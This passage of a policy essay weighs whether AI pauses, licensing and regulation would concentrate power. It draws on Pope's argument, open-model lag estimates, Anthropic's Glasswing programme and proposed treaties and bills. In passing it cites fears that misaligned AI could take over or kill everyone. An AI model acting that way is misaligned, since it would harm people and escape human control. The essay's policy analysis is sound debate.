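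Other estimates of how far open models lag range from 4 to 18 months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure deserves more weight because developers can tune their models to public tests. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives the widest range, 6 to 18 months, but presents it as remarkable that open labs have kept the gap so stable with far less money.

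The gap has also narrowed since Pope wrote. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, averaged models' scores on four tests, scaling each test so that the best result of the period was 100. Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of 2023, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, China's DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

This is the best evidence against Pope's economic claim, but it has two weaknesses. Raschka could compare only public models, and noted that the labs might have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the leader can do that the follower cannot. If AI improves twice as fast, a three-month lag leaves a gap in ability about twice as large. The gap could matter a great deal if the best AIs start to speed up their owners' research.

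### Who provides them and who controls them

Open weights do the most to increase the number of companies and people who can provide AI. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model and sell access to it, which limits what the leading companies can charge. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, reported in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. It also found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with a full account of the training data, so people can run and modify these models but cannot rebuild them.

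Even the largest providers do not have most of the world's AI hardware to themselves. Epoch AI estimated that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The same few cloud companies may still own much of this other compute.

Access to the most dangerous abilities has been much less equal. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It did not release the model to the public, but let selected organizations use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia among them. A private company had therefore chosen to give some of the richest companies in the world a powerful tool that almost everyone else lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*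 (2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 more organizations.

Pope was most concerned about lasting inequalities, and the gap in access under Glasswing partly closed within about nine weeks. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a model of the same class for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so the public got most of the general ability but not all of the hacking ability. Glasswing fits Pope's fears about who gets access first, but it fits his fears about how long the gap lasts less well, except for abilities that companies consider too dangerous to share.

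Control over what AIs do is the hardest of the three to measure. Users choose the tasks, and those with an open-weight model can also change its behaviour, but customers of a closed model depend on the company that runs it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) describes an Anthropic policy that could silently make answers worse for users who seemed to be training rival models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism from researchers, but Konwinski objected to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make this decision. Providers, large or small, have similar power over all their customers, which sales figures do not measure.

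Interconnects identified a way that control over the provision of AI could further concentrate its development. Closed labs may pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. If this works well, the companies with the most customers will get the best training data, and their better models will attract more customers. Smith assumes that wide use spreads the benefits of AI, but in this case it would also strengthen the leading developers.

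### How far Pope would decentralize

Pope told a commenter who raised terrorists and dictatorships that he did not want to prevent concentration by giving everyone unrestricted access to AI. But suppose an AI could help anyone design a cheap biological weapon. Someone would have to stop most people from using it, which would take surveillance and force, and whoever did this would have the kind of power Pope feared. It would also get harder as training gets cheaper, as Barnett argued about bans. Pope did not say how much centralization he would accept to prevent such weapons.

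The Windows on Theory researcher accepted that the risks are real, but warned that governments have often used real threats to take away people's freedom. The American government faced Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and terrorists in the years before Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance. The researcher judged in hindsight that neither threat had justified the loss of liberty.

A less drastic approach is to make society harder to attack, so that fewer AI abilities need to stay restricted. Laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and programmers can use AI to repair old software. Project Glasswing's partners did some of this by searching their own code for flaws before models like Mythos became widely available. The approach works less well against weapons for which nobody has a good defence.

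## Whether a pause would concentrate power further

Pope thought a uniform pause on the leading labs would "very likely reduce centralization" because other developers could catch up. Pausing only half of those labs would probably increase it, in his view, because the rest would pull further ahead. He also tentatively guessed that regulation that slowed hardware progress would reduce centralization, since large organizations gain the most from their greater access to compute.

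Pope even thought that AI regulation might reduce centralization on average, because countries that are behind in AI will probably have looser rules. They are further from building anything dangerous, so they have less reason to restrict it. Their people also seem keener on AI. He cited an Ipsos poll in which people in richer and more Western countries were less likely to agree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. He made an exception for China, where people are very optimistic about AI, but which is also ahead of most Western countries in AI, authoritarian and already powerful.

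The poll is weak evidence because public opinion does not determine a country's laws, and a country with loose rules still needs chips and engineers. The argument concerns the balance of power between countries, while most of Pope's essay is about the balance within them. A government that catches up with the United States could still use its new AI to monitor its own citizens.

### How a pause changes the gap

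This example uses invented numbers to illustrate Pope's two main cases. Suppose labs A and B are tied for the lead and lab C is 12 months behind. Each lab makes one month of progress per month unless a pause stops it. The table gives each lab's progress in months from C's starting point.

| | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 12 | 0 | C is 12 months behind two level leaders |
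| After six months with no pause | 18 | 18 | 6 | Nothing has changed |
| After a six-month pause for A and B | 12 | 12 | 6 | C is six months behind |
| After a six-month pause for A only | 12 | 18 | 6 | B leads A by six months and C by 12 |

The uniform pause halves C's gap to the front. The partial pause leaves that gap unchanged and makes B the only leader instead of one of two. C gains on A, though, so power spreads a little among the labs behind B.

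C catches up only because the pause does not stop it from advancing. This assumption fits Pope's wording, which covers only the leading labs. It also fits a ban on models above GPT-4's level, since a follower can keep advancing until it reaches the limit. If every developer had to stop advancing, C would still be 12 months behind when the pause ended.

The same detail matters for a conditional pause, the anonymous researcher's preferred option. If the danger level is 14 on this scale, A and B stop after two months, while C can continue for 14 months and catch up. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers tell one another whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that all of them then pause related work until they have adequate precautions. Under this scheme, C would also have to stop after two months, still 12 months behind. This is probably safer, but it doesn't reduce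 the leaders' advantage.

In *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, considers it lucky that the biggest AI companies have some culture of safety, and worries that a pause might let many less careful companies catch up. It proposes that the pause last until developers can prove that AI is safe to build, so that latecomers could not build unsafe AI afterwards. Pope wanted more developers to be close to the leaders, but he also expected alignment to go well.

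A pause that applies equally to every lab in one country may still be partial globally. China's best open-weight model trails the best public closed models by only about three months, so a six-month pause on American labs alone could put it about three months ahead if its developer kept up its pace. Pope's test gives no clear result here, because the new leader would be in an authoritarian country, but anyone could download its models if it kept releasing the weights.

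### Chips bought during a pause

The table is based on the assumption that everyone goes back to the same speed after the pause. A compute overhang would make that false, because it favours whoever has the most chips when training resumes, and leaders can keep buying hardware while they wait. One commenter under *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* noted that companies confident of a six-month limit would also keep building infrastructure and curating data.

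Suppose A and B come out of the uniform pause with enough extra chips to progress at double speed for six months. They go from 12 to 24 months of progress while C goes from 6 to 12, which restores the original 12-month gap. The companies that already spend the most on data centres would probably own much of the new hardware, so Pope's "very likely" is too confident for a short pause with a known end date. An open-ended pause gives these companies less reason to stockpile chips, since regulators might never approve the models they are preparing to train.

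PauseAI wants the pause to cover hardware improvements too, which would shrink the overhang. This agrees with Pope's guess about slower hardware progress, but that guess is open to doubt. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. Cheaper computation eventually lets small organizations train models that only the richest could once afford. Slower hardware progress would delay this and keep large companies' existing chips valuable for longer. Pope may still be right about the race for first place, where the biggest buyer of each new generation of chips has an advantage.

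### Who gives permission

Pope worried more about regulators with wide discretion than about pauses. He imagined people having to argue their case to an approval panel, possibly an automated one, before they could use an AI for something new. The panel could refuse because it found the purpose inappropriate or thought the applicant hadn't sufficiently considered people's jobs.

Pope objected that the panel could veto anything it disliked, so politicians would fight to control it and then use it against their opponents. He also argued that it would have a strong incentive never to recognize a solution to the alignment problem, since its power would depend on the problem remaining open. He compared the panel to an imaginary rule from the early days of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, that let the government stop any computer from communicating with others. Such a rule might have seemed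 minor then, but would now be a powerful means of censorship.

His alternative was a panel that could decide only on specific safety concerns, defined as narrowly and measured as objectively as possible. This would make the panel less useful to politicians, but it would not remove the incentive to keep finding danger, and narrow powers can still have broad effects. Barnett points out that American law allows new nuclear plants, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators can keep tightening safety rules.

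Manheim's proposed regulator, which Alexander likened to the US Food and Drug Administration, falls between Pope's two panels. It would sort future models into those that developers may release, those that need approval and those that nobody may build. Since routine uses would pass quickly, most people would never have to argue a case. But Manheim also wanted developers to register the intended applications of large models, and he left the lines between the three categories to negotiation. Pope wanted tight limits on discretion from the start, while Manheim thought technology would soon outpace any fixed policy.

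Congress now has three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

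Like Pope's panel, the MONITOR Act would give an agency a veto, but it would license models, whereas his panel would decide on every new use. How far the Act would concentrate power depends on the grounds on which the agency could refuse a licence and whether developers could appeal. Unlike Pope's panel, a licensing system that covers only release would let a company keep using a refused model internally while the public has nothing as good. Pope thought that rules entrenching unequal access to the best AI were among the most likely to centralize power.

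Without a licensing law, officials may still restrict AI models at their own discretion. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. During a 2026 argument over a plan to pace American frontier development, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog likewise said that the government was already blocking the release of models it considered a security risk, without a law for doing so. By Pope's standard, such discretion is worse than a licensing law with narrow criteria, because nobody outside the government can tell what the criteria are.

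### Protecting autonomy directly

Pope also suggested policies to protect individual freedom. Governments could set up an office to advise on how policies might support autonomy. They could forbid using AI regulation for political purposes, with oversight and a right of appeal. They could ban their own use of AI for mass censorship or control, and oppose such use abroad. They could also prevent the wealthy, political elites and security services from having far better AI than the public for long periods.

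Pope's most unusual proposal is a "right to refuse simulation", meant to stop people from building a model of someone to find out how to change that person's mind. A commenter asked whether this would require strict copyright rules on training data. Pope said it would not, because he objected only to imitations made without consent that are so accurate that whatever manipulates the model also works on the person. He would let people ask an AI to write in someone's style, but not collect a person's biometric and behavioural data, fit an AI to it and then search for images that make the AI respond more favourably to Pepsi. He was open to limiting the rule further, to people who build such a model in order to manipulate its subject.

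The clarification makes the right much more practical, but the right would still be hard to enforce. The attacker can run the simulation in private, and the victim sees only what seem to be ordinary events. Inspecting private computers for forbidden simulations would itself be a form of mass surveillance. The right would probably work best against companies, whose employees can report them and whose records a court can demand. The ban on censorship has a different weakness, because Pope addressed it to countries willing to adopt it, which would not include the governments he feared most.

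### Whether enforcement leads to tyranny

Belrose and Barnett fear that enforcing a global pause could lead to tyranny. Belrose cited Pope for this, but it goes well beyond Pope's argument. In the comments under the essay against a pause, Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30% to 40% if an effort to establish a global pause succeeded, and the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical alignment failure at 1% to 2%. On those figures, a successful pause would create at least 15 times as much risk as it could remove.

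Barnett explained how a pause might lead there. Countries cannot even agree to get rid of tax havens, and a country that broke a ban on AI would gain far more than a tax haven does. The ban would also have to restrict something that keeps getting cheaper. If it raised the price of hardware by 1,000%, price declines at the historical rate would undo the increase in about seven to ten years. Algorithms improve even faster. Barnett cited an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the compute needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halves every nine months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 10,000 over ten years. Much of this progress comes from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping it would mean policing what people normally consider free speech.

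Barnett did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He would have accepted one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the evidence fell well short of showing that. He also worried that the damage would outlast the pause, just as communist rule still affects politics in eastern Germany.

The anonymous researcher agreed that an indefinite pause would eventually need a global police state if research and hardware continued to improve. The researcher proposed banning those improvements too, and thought this would be much easier than monitoring everyone with a computer. This is right about hardware, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, but it is less convincing for algorithms, for the reason Barnett gave. The researcher also thought a pause's other effects would matter much more than centralization, so even if Pope's argument were correct,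 it would seldom decide whether to pause.

Manheim objected that Belrose had not said what kind of enforcement would lead to tyranny, since a new world body with military powers is very different from an ordinary treaty under which countries inspect one another. He thought most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and that none had produced a global tyranny. His examples included limits on nuclear weapons and the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Belrose allowed that an ordinary treaty might be enough, but thought this unlikely.

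The history supports Manheim's view for a pause of a few years. Frontier training still needs large data centres, and PauseAI argues that their buildings and power supplies make them hard to hide. Past treaties are a poorer guide to a pause lasting decades, because people still can't make nuclear weapons at home, whereas they might eventually be able to train advanced AI there. The risk of tyranny therefore depends heavily on how long the pause lasts, and Belrose's single range of 30% to 40% does not reflect this.

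Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, and that voters who dislike AI would stop supporting a ban once it affected their laptops. If Alexander is right, the danger is closer to the one Pope described. A global pause that only careful countries and companies obey is a partial pause, which lets everyone else take the lead.

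Alexander also feared the opposite failure, that policy would keep the world from ever getting AI. In that case, he gave civilization a more than 50% chance of collapsing or going badly wrong within a century, partly because of rising totalitarianism. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* disputes this prediction, along with Belrose's and Barnett's, and points out that economic growth and innovation have continued in other industries when one was held back. That is a fair reply to the prediction of collapse, but it does not address Barnett's point about what enforcement would involve.

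Bensinger rejected the comparison. He wrote that he would prefer almost any proposal to the status quo if it stopped progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He expects such AI to kill everyone, no matter who builds it. For anyone who agrees, Pope's test is useful at most for choosing between equally effective pauses.

### Plans that take concentration into account

Later proposals aim to slow AI without giving anyone too much power. PauseAI lists centralization among the things that might go wrong and acknowledges that it could increase the risk of a takeover. Its concern is narrower than Pope's because it is about a single organization developing AI for the whole world. PauseAI says such a project would be easier to control but would create a single point of failure, and does not propose one.

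The plan that follows Pope most closely is *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* (2025), which links to his essay. It puts all frontier companies on the same yearly schedule:

1. Companies register their plans in advance, including how they expect the model to behave and when they would stop training.
2. On 1 January the regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs, and the registered runs can begin.
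3. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, so nobody gains by rushing.
4. It tests them over the next six months, and rival companies may try to show that a model is unsafe.
5. Models that pass can go on sale on 31 December, and alignment researchers study them for a year.
6. If no model passes, the regulator delays the next increase. Models two or three generations old need no oversight.

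Several companies would normally have approved models at any time, and the regulator would have no authority to judge a model's politics or decide how people used it. This is close to Pope's narrow panel combined with a series of short uniform pauses. Because the limit keeps rising, there should be less unused compute to cause a sudden jump.

The plan's main safeguard against a regulator that never approves a model is the automatic release of older generations from oversight, so its author concludes that the worst outcome is delay. But a generation gets older only when the regulator permits a larger one, and step 6 lets the regulator withhold that permission whenever every model fails. One commenter predicted that this would become an unlimited pause in practice as models approached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commenter also thought that a company with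 a sudden algorithmic advance might never submit its model and would use it privately. A fixed date on which older limits expire would prevent an unlimited pause, but it would also release models that had failed for good reason.

International proposals have to divide power between governments as well. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring strict oversight of AI development above a compute threshold. Under the treaty, a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Spreading this authority across many institutes makes it harder for one government to capture, though a government could still refuse to obey.

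MIRI's researchers went further in late 2025 with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed that the United States and China lead an agreement to stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI. Governments would limit the scale of training, track AI chips and check how their owners used them. They would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify, much as the anonymous researcher had suggested. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that the political will did not yet exist.

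By Pope's test, the agreement would have mixed effects. Companies below the limit could catch up with the leaders, but the two most powerful governments in AI would gain authority over everyone's chips and research. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking who would decide when such a pause could end, and what would happen if only one country thought it should. Ball also asked whether the United States would need capital controls to stop investors from funding chip factories and AI labs in other countries, and would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and semiconductor engineers. Such measures would give governments new power over where some people may invest and travel, though they would fall far short of the worldwide police state Barnett feared. Governments' power would grow further if more countries became able to build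 frontier models.
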